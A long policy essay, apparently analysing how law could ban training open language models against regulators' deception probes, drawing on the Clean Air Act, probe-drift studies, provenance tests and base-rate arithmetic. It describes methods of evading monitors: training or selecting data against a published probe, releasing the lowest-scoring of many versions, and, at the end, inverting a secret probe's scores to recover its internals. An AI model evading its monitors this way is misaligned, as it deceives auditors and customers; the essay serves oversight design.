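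Guidance is quick to issue and lets a government try out requirements before making them compulsory, but thousands of small developers may never adopt it. Tort law can cover harms that no legislator foresaw, but only after they happen, and the injured person has to prove that the developer was careless when the developer holds the evidence. For example, a shopper who bought shoes because of an invented shortage would have to find out how the company trained its assistant.

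Despite these drawbacks, Williams and colleagues would begin with guidance and upstream rules, which would make developers consider how others might modify their models. Duties for fine-tuners would come later, if governments found enough harm from modified models to justify them. These duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated, and only if the fine-tuner had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had other reasons to suspect an unacceptable risk. The fine-tuner would then have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

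The six-person company would probably escape, because its base model is too small for most existing rules. Even if a law lowered its threshold to 5 × 10^23 operations to cover that model, the company could still argue that it had altered no safeguard, since the regulator's probe is not part of the model. Heavy computation is one proposed warning sign, and the paper mentions 10% of the threshold for original models as a possible level. That would be 5 × 10^22 operations, about 10,000 times what the company used. A legislator could fix this by counting training against a protected monitor as a change to a safeguard.

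The advice to wait for evidence of harm suits this ban less well. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Training against a monitor makes this even harder to prove, because a successful breach removes a warning that an investigator would have relied on, and a regulator could wait years while breaches went unnoticed.

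### What other industries ask of people who modify products

Other industries already divide responsibility along a supply chain, and Williams and colleagues describe several examples. A company that makes a generic drug has to show that the drug is equivalent to the original. Companies need approval from European and British regulators for any major change to a licensed medicine, but only have to notify them of a minor one.

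Aviation has the closest equivalent to fine-tuning. Anyone who wants to modify a certified aircraft, for instance by fitting winglets, needs a supplemental type certificate. The applicant has to show that the whole aircraft is still safe, and a sufficiently extensive change may require certification as a new design. Under a similar rule, the six-person company would have to show that an auditor could still trust the probe's readings on its assistant.

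Regulators could not approve models as fast as people make them. Hugging Face gains up to 3,000 models a day. If each took an hour to review, the regulator would need 375 reviewers working eight hours a day, every day. They would spend most of their time on models that nobody had trained against a monitor.

The rules for chemicals and food are less demanding. In the EU, sellers of some bomb-making chemicals must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. A fine-tuning service could check its customers in the same way. American makers of food additives must give adequate directions for safe use. A developer could similarly tell fine-tuners which probes to leave out of training.

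EU food businesses must also know who supplied each product and whom they sold it to. If an ingredient is contaminated, investigators can trace it in both directions, although no business needs to know the whole chain. The six-person company could easily name its base model and the retailers that bought the assistant. Such records stop at a public download, because the supplier often does not know who took the file.

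### Adapters, hosts and deployers

Williams and colleagues leave hosting platforms to later research. Tse and colleagues include them, and argue that model adapters (their term for fine-tuners), hosting services and downstream deployers each need internal governance suited to their role. They reason that the developer's controls do not come with the weights, so hosting platforms and deployers have to take over checking customers and monitoring use.

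According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. These steps could not prevent the altered versions that Stokel-Walker found on Hugging Face.

The framework is more specific about developers than about anyone downstream. For developers, it lists governance committees, risk assessments before release and emergency plans, but it has no such list for a six-person company or a shop. It also describes as unsettled the question of who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes after release. As a partial answer, it recommends that model cards describe how developers monitor a model's internal reasoning and what risks the monitoring misses. That would help an honest fine-tuner, but an authority dealing with a dishonest one would still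 need to know whom to hold responsible.

Deployers deserve more attention than they have had so far. In the invented case, the retailers deployed the assistant, and their demand for a low score gave the company its reason to cheat. They could have asked for a signed statement about the training along with the score. A retailer has a contract with its supplier, so it can insist on such a statement more easily than a platform can.

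### How the Clean Air Act divides the work

American law has divided responsibility for vehicle exhaust among several parties for decades. Section 203 of the Clean Air Act prohibits manufacturers from selling a new vehicle without a certificate that it conforms to the emission rules. It also prohibits anyone from removing or disabling the emission controls, or from making, selling or installing a part if "a principal effect" of that part is to defeat them.

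The Act requires different states of mind for these offences. A manufacturer that sells an uncertified car breaks the law whether or not it knew, and so does anyone who disables a control before the first buyer takes delivery. After delivery, a person is guilty of tampering only if they act knowingly. Someone who deals in defeat parts is liable if they know, or should know, that people buy or use the parts to disable controls.

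Congress took 20 years to reach this arrangement. In 1970 it forbade manufacturers and dealers to knowingly disable emission controls after a sale. In 1977 it extended the ban to repair shops, other vehicle businesses and fleet operators. Only in 1990 did it cover private owners and make it an offence to make or sell parts that defeat the controls. Williams and colleagues recommend roughly the same order for AI.

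The closest parallel to an audit monitor is a car's onboard diagnostic system, which reports whether the emission controls are working. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency accepts a repair if whoever made it had a reasonable basis for believing it would not worsen emissions. But under the agency's 2020 policy, anyone who interferes with the diagnostic system may face enforcement regardless of the effect on emissions. A car with altered diagnostics may still run clean, just as the shopping assistant may have stopped lying, but the inspector can no longer tell. A ban on training against monitors rests on the same reasoning.

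In January 2026 the Justice Department stopped criminally prosecuting people who sell defeat devices, although it may still seek civil penalties, according to Guillén (2026), in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’*. The department said it wanted to use resources efficiently and avoid "overcriminalization", as quoted in National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). CBS News reported that lawyers for Tracy Coiteux, a body shop owner appealing her conviction for tampering, argued that the Clean Air Act does not require anyone to maintain diagnostic software, so tampering with it could only be a civil violation. A ban on training against monitors should therefore explicitly protect the monitor itself, so that nobody can argue that only the model's behaviour matters.

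### A company that supplied the tools

The ban on defeat parts also covers some software. EZ Lynk sold a device that plugs into a vehicle's diagnostic port, along with an app and a cloud service. According to the government, outside technicians used the company's free software to write "tunes" that reprogram an engine, and drivers downloaded them from EZ Lynk's cloud. Many of these were "delete tunes", which disable emission controls. EZ Lynk replied that it had not written them.

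In *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the government's case continue. The judges looked at what the system did in practice rather than what its makers intended, and they accepted that the government had adequately alleged knowledge. The lower court had pointed to posts in a Facebook group run by EZ Lynk, where drivers discussed deleting their emission controls.

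EZ Lynk also claimed protection under Section 230. The Second Circuit rejected this defence at that stage because the government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with makers of delete tunes before launch, which would mean it had "directly and materially contributed" to them. The court did not decide whether software counts as "information" under Section 230, though it noted that two other appeals courts had treated it that way. A platform that only stores the shopping assistant would therefore have a better defence than a company that helped build an evasion tool.

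The ruling concerned only the government's allegations, and no court will test them at trial. Pickup Truck Talk's *DOJ Drops EZ Lynk Diesel Tuner Lawsuit After 5-Year Legal Fight* (2026) reports that the two sides jointly filed to dismiss the case on 10 July 2026. Earlier that year, the government had demanded records from Apple, Google, Amazon and Walmart that could have identified more than 100,000 users, including people who had never disabled anything. EZ Lynk presented the end of the case as a victory for customers' privacy and the right to repair.

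Politicians also have reasons to go easy on individuals. On 29 June, President Trump signed a memorandum asking the EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their vehicles' original configuration. He complained that "they were arresting people for fixing their car" (Marquette (2026), in *Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars*). Arnold & Porter think the memorandum changes little, because the EPA already concentrated on companies and repair shops. A ban on training against monitors could provoke the same complaint on behalf of hobbyists, even if the authority never intended to pursue them.

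In July 2026 the EPA also proposed removing a safeguard that manufacturers build into diesel trucks, which reduces the engine's power if the driver lets the exhaust-cleaning fluid run out. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), submitted with seven other environmental groups, argues that this would encourage tampering. The groups estimate that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, nitrogen oxide emissions from all heavy vehicles between 2027 and 2055 could rise by as much as 38%. That figure is the top of a range calculated by opponents of the proposal, but it shows why a legislator would want the product itself to resist tampering.

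### What carries over to AI models

A ban on training against monitors could borrow the Act's structure as follows:

| Offence under the Clean Air Act | Knowledge required | Equivalent for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer sells a vehicle without a certificate | None | A developer releases a model that it trained against a protected monitor |
| Anyone disables an emission control after sale | Must act knowingly | A fine-tuner trains a released model against the monitor |
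| Anyone makes, sells or installs a defeat part | Knows or should know | A supplier offers data, software or an add-on that mainly serves to evade the monitor |

The strict standard for developers is easier to defend than strict liability for what strangers do, because it covers only the developer's own training. It would apply to an accident like Google's if the affected model reached the public. A large developer has the staff and records to find such an error before release, so the standard is less harsh than it may sound, and the law could reduce the penalty if the developer reported the error promptly.

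A requirement that fine-tuners act knowingly would excuse the company that turned on an "honesty reward" without reading the documentation. The rule on suppliers makes this leniency more acceptable, because whoever disguised the regulator's probe as an honesty reward knew what it was. The vendor that used the probe to select "high-quality" sales conversations also knew. A duty divided only among developers, fine-tuners and platforms would not cover a vendor that is none of these, even though one such vendor might supply hundreds of companies.

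Tse and colleagues argue that ordinary users don't need to know how to remove safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and release the result for everyone. A small LoRA file that makes any copy of a popular model evade the probe would be the monitoring equivalent of a defeat part. The words "a principal effect" would exclude general training software, even though someone could use it to evade a monitor. But they might also let suppliers avoid the rule by selling a product in separate parts. In the EZ Lynk case, the lower court dismissed the claim against an affiliate that sold only the plug-in device, because the device could not defeat anything by itself.

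The comparison is weaker for the platform because the Act has no separate offence for merely storing someone else's software. Platforms would need their own duties, such as removing a model after an authority notifies them.

Cars are also much easier to track than copied model files. A car has an owner, a registration and, in many places, a regular inspection, while a copied model file has none of these and may run at a hundred businesses under different names. Yet even though vehicles are registered, the government went to app stores and retailers to find EZ Lynk's users.

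Inspectors can also check a car without relying on its diagnostics, as researchers did when they exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road. Auditors have no equally direct way to measure deception. A mechanic can return a car to its certified configuration, but a fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from the original, so the law can't treat every change to the developer's version as tampering.

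A truck maker can build in a limit on engine power, but nobody knows how to make an open model stop working when someone trains it against a probe. The developer can test its model and warn people, but most of the prevention falls to fine-tuners and their suppliers.

### When each party blames the next

Suppose an authority finds that the shopping assistant still lies and the probe no longer flags the lies. The retailer says it bought the product in good faith. The six-person company says ordinary fine-tuning must have shifted the probe's readings. The developer says the probe worked when it released the model, and the platform says it only stored a file. If the law divides the duty among all of them, the authority may be unable to penalise anyone.

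Sharing a single penalty would make this worse. Suppose a check costs $4,000 and would reduce the expected fines for a breach by $9,000, so it is worth doing. If three parties split the fines equally, each would save only $3,000 by paying for the check, so each would prefer to leave it to the others. A party that bore the whole fine would have a reason to pay for the check itself.

The Clean Air Act mostly avoids this problem because its offences concern separate acts. A mechanic who disables an emissions control cannot escape liability by showing that the manufacturer also broke the law. Legislators could do the same for AI by penalising the developer for failing to test, the fine-tuner for the forbidden training, and the platform for ignoring a notice. Each would then face the full penalty for its own conduct. This would not resolve cases in which the authority knows that somebody trained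 the model against a monitor but doesn't know who.

The law needs a default for that case. Williams and colleagues mention a presumption of responsibility as one possible reform of tort law, under which a party counts as responsible unless it shows otherwise. They do not develop the idea or say whom it should cover.

The original developer is the easiest party to find. To rebut the presumption, it could give the auditor a copy of each model at release to check with a held-out probe. The check would take little work and would show whether the problem began with the developer. But once the developer had cleared itself, the authority might still have 2,000 derivatives to investigate. The presumption would also be unfair to the developer of an older model if it had kept no suitable evidence.

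A better default is to hold whoever supplies the model to customers responsible, and to adopt the food industry's rule that each business must be able to identify its direct suppliers and customers. The retailer would clear itself by naming the six-person company and showing that it had not trained the assistant itself. The company would then have to produce its training code, data and settings. If it could not, it would remain responsible. The firm that later tuned the assistant for its own catalogue could clear itself by showing its own records and naming the company as its source.

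The Clean Air Act makes it an offence to refuse access to records that the law requires, and a similar rule would give the company less to gain by deleting its files. But an honest company might lose its files in a computer failure, so the presumption should lead to measures such as withdrawing the model rather than to a criminal conviction.

Contracts can change who ends up paying. Williams and colleagues note that terms of service may include an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses. A large retailer could demand one from the six-person company, but a company that small could not cover a large claim, so the retailer would still have good reason to ask about the training. The law should let the parties share costs this way without letting either hand off the duty it owes the authority.

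Large developers need one further rule, because a developer could have a subsidiary fine-tune its model, and the subsidiary might then claim the more lenient knowledge standard for fine-tuners. Under the test of economic authority, the subsidiary's work would count as the parent's own, and the stricter standard would apply.

The default also fails when a model can be traced only to an anonymous account. In that case, the law would only need to hold the platform responsible if it kept the model online after the authority had told it to take the model down. The uploader would escape punishment, but the platform would stop distributing the file. If platforms were instead responsible for every uploader they could not identify, they would demand identification from every student and hobbyist, or remove their models.

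The presumption would work for the six-person company, which has a name and customers, only if the law specified what the company had to disprove. Otherwise, the company might truthfully say that its training objective never included the probe, even though it had used the probe to choose which conversations to train on.

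## What counts as a breach, and whether it can be proved

Whether the six-person company broke the ban by using the probe only to choose its data depends on how the law defines the breach. A legislator could choose among three definitions:

- Purpose: the fine-tuner meant to lower the monitor's score.
- Use: the monitor's output entered the training.
- Effect: the monitor works worse on the model afterwards.

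The company is in breach under a purpose test, because it wanted to get past the probe. Under a use test, it is in breach only if choosing the data counts as part of the training. Under an effect test, the answer depends on whether the assistant still lies. If it does, the probe now misses those lies and the company is in breach. If the assistant has really stopped lying, its low score is accurate and the probe works as well as before, so the company is not in breach.

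An authority could apply the effect definition by testing the finished model, but the purpose and use definitions depend on facts that only the company knows.

### Six harder cases

A supplier of hospital software fine-tunes an open model on clinical questions and answers. The supplier has never heard of the deception probe, but after the fine-tuning, the probe misses lies it used to detect. The supplier is in breach if breach is defined by effect, but not if it is defined by purpose or by use of the probe.

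A start-up notices that its tutoring assistant invents sources, and trains it against the published probe to make it more honest. This would breach a rule against using the probe in training. It would also breach a rule against training intended to lower the probe's score, because the start-up meant to lower the score, even if only as a means to honesty. A legislator could require an intention to mislead auditors, but then the six-person company would also say that it only wanted an honest assistant.

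Under the effect definition, the start-up is in breach if the probe works worse after training, which is likely if the probe stays fixed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that when models were trained against fixed harmfulness probes, the probes stopped flagging them, but the models still complied with harmful requests. Training against dishonesty probes that were repeatedly refitted raised a model's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on a test that pressures it to lie. The use definition therefore restricts the start-up little if the ban protects only auditors' monitors, because the start-up can train against its own probes and keep refitting them, which also works better than using a fixed probe.

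Another company trains twelve versions of an assistant without any probe, scores all twelve, and releases the one with the lowest score. It is guilty by purpose. By use it is innocent on a literal reading, because the training was over before the probe ran. It is innocent by effect as well, since the probe reads each version as accurately as it ever did. Buyers still lose something. In the invented figures used earlier, 10 of every 100 deceptive assistants passed the probe. If all twelve versions are deceptive and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

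1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72.

Versions built on the same base resemble one another, so the real chance would be lower, but a pass from the best of twelve versions is still weaker evidence than a pass from the only version scored. The law should not forbid companies to check their models before release, but it could require them to disclose how many versions they scored, so that the auditor can give the result less weight.

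Suppose a hobbyist merges two models from a hosting platform by averaging their parameters, unaware that a stranger trained one of them against the probe. The hobbyist did not intend to evade the probe and trained nothing, so the hobbyist breaches only a rule defined by effect, and only if the evasion survives the merge. The stranger breaches a rule defined by purpose or by use. If the hobbyist knew about the earlier training, a ban on knowingly supplying such models would apply.

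In the fifth case, a regulator publishes the example passages it used to fit the probe, and a company's web crawler collects that page along with millions of others. The company is innocent under the purpose definition because it acted without intent. Under the use definition, the answer depends on what "output" means. People wrote the passages, so the probe's output is only the scores it gives them. If the page also lists those scores, the model has technically trained on the probe's output, although nobody used the scores to reward or select anything. A sensible law would require that someone used the scores to decide something. Under the effect definition, the company is guilty if the probe then works worse. Regulators could make this case rarer by putting a unique string of characters in everything they publish about a probe, as makers of AI benchmarks already do, so that developers can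 find the material and filter it out.

In the final case, a researcher trains a model to defeat the probe so that auditors can see what a failure looks like. This is a breach under all three definitions, because the purpose of the experiment is to make the probe fail. Only an exemption for labelled research models can protect this work.

| Case | Purpose | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fine-tuning that shifts the readings | Innocent | Innocent | Guilty |
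| Published probe used in good faith | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty if the probe works worse |
| Lowest-scoring version released | Guilty | Innocent, unless the law covers selection | Innocent |
| Merge with a stranger's evasive model | Innocent | Innocent | Guilty if the evasion survives |
| Probe material in collected data | Innocent | Innocent if the scores decided nothing | Guilty if the probe works worse |
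| Researcher's test model | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

The use definition gives the most sensible results, once it covers the selection of data and versions. The effect definition can make people guilty of a breach they could not have known about. How unfair that would be depends on how often ordinary fine-tuning damages a probe.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to behaviour

Harmless training data can make a model much less safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes two versions of Llama 3 that at first resisted every attack in the test. After they were fine-tuned on only 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time against one version and 85.7% against the other. The models' skills, such as answering science questions, declined much less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025)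 reviews similar findings, including a Llama 2 chat model that became less safe after training on school maths problems. Tse and colleagues list this unintended loss of safety among the accident risks of open models.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) finds no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. The UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. According to the paper, training on clinical questions rewards a model for complying with instructions, which may make it less likely to refuse harmful ones.

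An effect test has to distinguish a change in the model's honesty from damage to the probe. If the hospital supplier's model lies more often after fine-tuning and the probe flags it more often, the probe is working. The auditor has to compare the probe's readings with independent checks of whether the model's answers were honest, both before and after fine-tuning.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to probes

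Duan (2026) made that comparison in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, using four kinds of probe on two open models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests the model should refuse. Duan fitted each probe to the original model, froze the probe, and ran it on versions of the model with routine changes.

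The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Duan counted a drop of 0.05 or more as large and a probe below 0.70 as unusable.

Compressing a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits did little harm to the probes. It caused large drops in probe performance in about 2% of tests and made no probe unusable. Fine-tuning caused large drops in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and made about 14% of the probes unusable, though none of the training was related to evading a probe. If the law treated a large drop as a breach, 752 of the 1,680 fine-tuning tests would have counted as breaches. Those tests covered only 14 fine-tuned versions, each tested with many probes, so the figures do not give the share of fine-tuners who would be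 in breach, but that share would clearly not be small.

The verdict would also depend heavily on what the probe looks for. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, while probes for requests the model should refuse had one in only 8%. None of the four types of probe tested detects deception, so these results don't show how often the regulator's probe would have a large drop.

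Retailers who demand a passing score care about the pass mark as well as the ranking, and the pass mark is less stable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probes and pass marks to updated versions of public models. When Mistral 7B went from its base version to its chat version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUC, which measures ranking, moved by less than 0.006. False alarms at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

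Nine of those ten increases came from updates that started with a base model. Among the eight updates to models that had already had chat training, one caused more than twice as many false alarms and another made the probe flag far fewer prompts. Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference between the two groups to the kind of update, because they fed prompts to the models differently in the two halves of their study, and those halves nearly match the two groups. The update that made the probe flag fewer prompts was an official new release of Mistral's chat model. The share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, so a drop in detections can have an innocent cause.

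Well-intentioned training can disturb the pass mark most. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Alpaca and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of examples meant to teach safe behaviour. At the worst-affected layer, Alpaca raised the false-alarm rate to at most 1.6 times its target, while the safety examples raised it to 10 to 21 times the target. A strict effect test could therefore be hardest on companies trying to make a model safer.

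Two other papers also found that the underlying information usually survives further training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, moved probes for harmful requests from four base models to later models built on them, and their AUC on the main test changed by no more than 0.027. But on models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, up from 29% to 42%, when the threshold was left unchanged. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes on small models became little better than guessing within 1,500 further training steps, but a correction fitted without labelled examples restored them in all nine cases tried.

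Refitting the probe does little to fix the effect test, because a new probe can work whether the old one failed by accident or because of forbidden training. Duan's results seem to support reading a successful refit as a sign of accidental drift, since retrained probes typically recovered 98% of the lost accuracy. But fresh probes also detected harmfulness in the models that the ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers had trained against fixed probes. An auditor can use a new probe to learn how the model behaves, but can learn little from it about what the fine-tuner did.

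A fine-tune's effect on a monitor is therefore a good reason to investigate but a poor definition of the offence. It could also justify a milder duty. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning, and a law could bar sellers from advertising a probe score until an auditor has confirmed that the probe still works on the modified model. The hospital supplier could comply without anyone accusing it of wrongdoing.

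The ban could then say that a person must not let a protected monitor's scores, or those of a copy or imitation, determine what the training rewards, which data it uses, or which version they release without disclosing the selection. The knowledge requirement for fine-tuners would still apply. A company that fits its own deception probe may still end up with one like the regulator's, because both are looking for the same thing in the same model. It is probably fairest to ask where the company's probe came from. If the company collected its own examples and never consulted the regulator's probe, the resemblance should not count against it.

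### Training records and people who were there

Under this definition, the best evidence is the fine-tuner's training code, settings, data, and log of the loss at each step. If the loss included the probe's score, the code will show it.

An authority can also check whether the files are genuine by repeating the training. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, a rerun of the six-person company's training would take about 13 hours and cost $40. Different data would produce a different model, so the rerun would expose a company that handed over the wrong files. Even the right files would not produce an exact match. Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of chip and got identical activations at only 1 of 17 layers, though the probe's false-alarm rate changed by less than 1%. The authority would need to decide in advance how close a match to require.

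A successful rerun shows which conversations the company trained on, but not how it chose them. The probe's mistakes can help show that. Suppose the probe wrongly flags 5% of honest conversations. If someone at the company read through the data and removed the lies, the probe should still flag about 1,000 of the remaining 20,000 conversations. If it flags almost none, someone sorted the data with the probe or a close imitation. A data vendor could have done this, in which case the authority can trace the vendor through the company's invoice.

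A declaration is weaker evidence than a log, but it makes a lie easier to punish. The authority might struggle to prove that the company knew it was training against a protected monitor. It may be easier to prove that the company signed a declaration that no protected probe had scored its data when one had. The declaration should therefore cover facts that an engineer can check, and the authority should decide whether they amount to a breach.

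Only insiders can say much about a company's purpose. An employee might have kept the message in which a colleague proposed filtering the conversations until the score came down. But in a company of six, everyone would guess who had talked. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks at frontier developers, but not the staff of a company like this one. A ban that relied on insiders would need to protect the employees and contractors of small firms. An authority should also ask for documents before acting, because a former employee with a grudge can invent a breach.

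### Comparing a published probe with a held-out one

When there are no files, or the authority needs a reason to ask for them, it can compare the published probe with a secret, held-out one.

The auditor collects conversations in which the assistant says something false about stock and runs both probes on them. Suppose that on the original model the published probe catches 80% of such lies and the held-out probe 78%. On the company's version, the published probe catches 5% and the held-out probe 74%. The assistant still lies, but only the probe the company could download now misses most of the lies. If both detection rates had fallen to 40%, ordinary drift would be a more natural explanation. If the assistant no longer lied when given the chance, the auditor would have no lies on which to test the probes.

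A gap between the probes is suspicious but does not prove a breach. Two probes fitted to different examples may drift by different amounts under innocent training. The auditor would first have to measure how large the gap usually gets, for instance by fine-tuning a few hundred copies of the model on medical, legal and retail data without involving any probe. A gap of 69 percentage points is strong evidence if none of these copies shows one that large. If 2% of them do, the comparison has a false-alarm rate of 2%.

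The comparison can also miss a model that was trained against a probe, because neither probe may detect anything. Training against one probe may disrupt a similar one, and Shire and Kim cite research in which a fine-tuned model, when a trigger was present, evaded monitors that had not been used in its training.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Tests of whether one model descends from another help in several of the six cases. They can show that the hobbyist's merged model contains the stranger's, or that a retailer's chatbot runs on the six-person company's assistant. The auditor can also use them to determine which model's probe to use. Casper and colleagues list provenance and forensics among the open technical problems for open-weight models, but researchers have made progress on both.

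When the auditor has both files, comparing the parameters is the most direct method. When the model runs behind a website, the auditor sees only its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this situation. The tester sends the same random, unfinished pieces of text to both models and counts how often they continue with the same token:

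similarity = matching tokens ÷ number of prompts

Unrelated models sometimes agree by coincidence, especially if they learned from similar data. The tester therefore measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models that are not its parents. Suppose the suspect matches the alleged parent on 450 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 200. Chance alone would shift those counts by only a few dozen, so the suspect very probably descends from the alleged parent.

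When the test was run on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the relationships that existed. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and Nikolić and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origins. They point out that a wrong answer can lead to a lawsuit or force a company to retrain a model it was entitled to use.

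Another approach is to examine the pattern of activations inside the model when it refuses a request. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this pattern identified the correct family, out of six, for all 76 derivatives tested. The margin between the correct family and the next best match was narrowest for merged models, so this evidence may be weaker in the hobbyist's case.

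*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest exercise of this kind, looked for "uncensored" models, meaning models without effective safeguards against harmful content, without testing most of them. The researchers gathered 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and used the models' descriptions to map which other models and datasets each one came from. They labelled a small share by hand, then trained a program to extend those labels to related models on the map, which they call "guilt by association". The program labelled 11,598 models as uncensored.

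In tests on models that already had labels, 98.85% of the program's "uncensored" verdicts were correct. Lin and colleagues also ran 84 of the models labelled uncensored and confirmed every label. At the 1.15% error rate from the first tests, about 133 of the 11,598 labels would still be wrong. The program labelled Llama 3.2 1B uncensored although it had been through safety training, apparently because its description included a disclaimer that its output could be unpredictable. Other errors involved models whose pages had little information about their origins.

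The study shows that an authority could map the models related to a known offender across a large platform, but also that such a relationship proves little about conduct. The most downloaded model on the list was the original Mistral 7B, which was included because it never had a moderation mechanism, not because its developer had removed one. Likewise, a model that descends from the six-person company's assistant may have inherited the evasion, or later training may have undone it. Descent is a good reason to test the model and question its owner.

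*DistDNA* (2026), which describes another method based on models' answers, also warns that a false attribution can do legal and reputational harm, especially when the true parent is missing from the set of models the tester compares. For serious uses, it calls for supporting documents or a comparison of parameters, an honest statement of uncertainty, and a way to contest the result.

### How a good test produces mostly false accusations

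Suppose a popular model has 30,000 derivatives, and 100 of their makers trained against the probe. An authority has a test that catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags only 2% of everyone else. It runs the test on every derivative:

- true accusations: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false accusations: 29,900 × 0.02 = 598

Of the 693 people accused, 95 are guilty, so about 14% of accusations are correct. The share is this low, even though the test is very accurate, because innocent fine-tuners outnumber violators by 299 to 1.

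Published accuracy figures can hide this. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), which tests for models trained on another model's answers, measured its error rates on 100 positive and 100 negative simulations and acknowledges that real populations may not be evenly split. In an evenly split population of 200, the authority's test would make 95 true accusations and 2 false ones, so 98% of its accusations would be correct.

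A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the 693, makes accusations much more reliable if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It flags 95% of the 95 violators, or about 90, and 2% of the 598 innocent people, or about 12. About 88% of accusations are then correct, but the two tests together miss about ten violators.

Everything depends on that independence. If the first test is a gap between two probes and the second is a gap between two other probes, the same unusual but innocent fine-tuning could set off both. Suppose half of the 598 innocent people fail the second test as well:

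| | Violators accused | Innocent people accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95 | 598 | 14% |
| Second test with independent mistakes | 90 | 12 | 88% |
| Second test that repeats half the mistakes | 90 | 299 | 23% |

The second test should therefore be an inspection of the records, which would complement a probe comparison much better than another probe would. Drift in a model's activations cannot change which conversations its maker bought or how the training code calculated the loss.

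The authority can also be more selective about which models it tests. Suppose 1,000 of the derivatives are on sale to buyers who ask for a low score, and 80 of the 100 violators are among them. Testing only those models, once each, would produce 76 true accusations and about 18 false ones, so about 80% of the accusations would be correct. The authority would miss the 20 violators who had some other motive, but it would spare nearly all the students and hobbyists.

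### Who has to prove what

A single test that is right 14% of the time justifies only a letter asking for records. The authority should not publish the names of the 693, because most of them have done nothing wrong and would still lose customers.

In civil cases, courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Two independent tests would meet that standard numerically, but 12 of the 102 people accused would still be innocent, and courts are rightly uneasy about deciding a case on statistics alone. At this stage it is reasonable to shift the burden to the fine-tuner, who has the evidence and can easily produce it. The fine-tuner would have to explain what its training rewarded, how it chose its data and how many versions it scored.

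A fine-tuner's silence could justify withdrawing the assistant from sale, but fines for the forbidden training need more evidence, such as a rerun of the training that does not reproduce the model, or a dataset missing the examples that the probe falsely flags. In a criminal case, the burden of proof should stay with the authority throughout. The authority would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the fine-tuner knew about the monitor and used it, and it would seldom succeed without internal messages or a witness.

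An honest company also needs a way to be cleared. If the rerun reproduces the company's assistant, and the company's data still contain the thousand or so honest conversations that the probe flags by mistake, the authority should state in writing that it found no breach. The auditor should then refit the probe for that assistant, because the retailers are still using the wrong readings that led to the investigation.

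## Whether publishing the probes invites evasion

When the auditor refits the probe for the six-person company's assistant, it has to decide whether to publish the new version. The company could train directly against the old one only because the regulator had put it online. But if the regulator had kept it secret, the retailers could not have run it themselves, and an honest company that failed could not have found out why.

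### Method, data and parameters

A regulator might publish only its method: the behaviour the probe should detect, the model layer it reads, how the regulator fitted it and how often it errs. A fine-tuner could use that description to build a similar probe, but would have to write its own example conversations, and the result would differ somewhat from the regulator's probe.

If the model is open, publishing a probe's training data lets anyone run the same passages through the model, record the activations and fit almost the same probe, even if the regulator never releases the probe's weights. The data is less useful to outsiders if the model is closed, because they cannot record its activations.

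With the parameters, a fine-tuner can skip that work and run the exact probe at every training step. The parameters also show whether to raise or lower each activation to reduce the total. In the two-activation example, w was (2, −1), so lowering the first activation by 1 takes 2 off the total, and raising the second by 1 takes off another 1. Training software does this calculation automatically for thousands of activations.

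A secret probe can also leak through its scores. Suppose the regulator keeps w and b to itself but runs a website that scores any conversation. A fine-tuner who knows which layer the probe reads can turn each score back into the total behind it:

total = ln(score / (1 − score))

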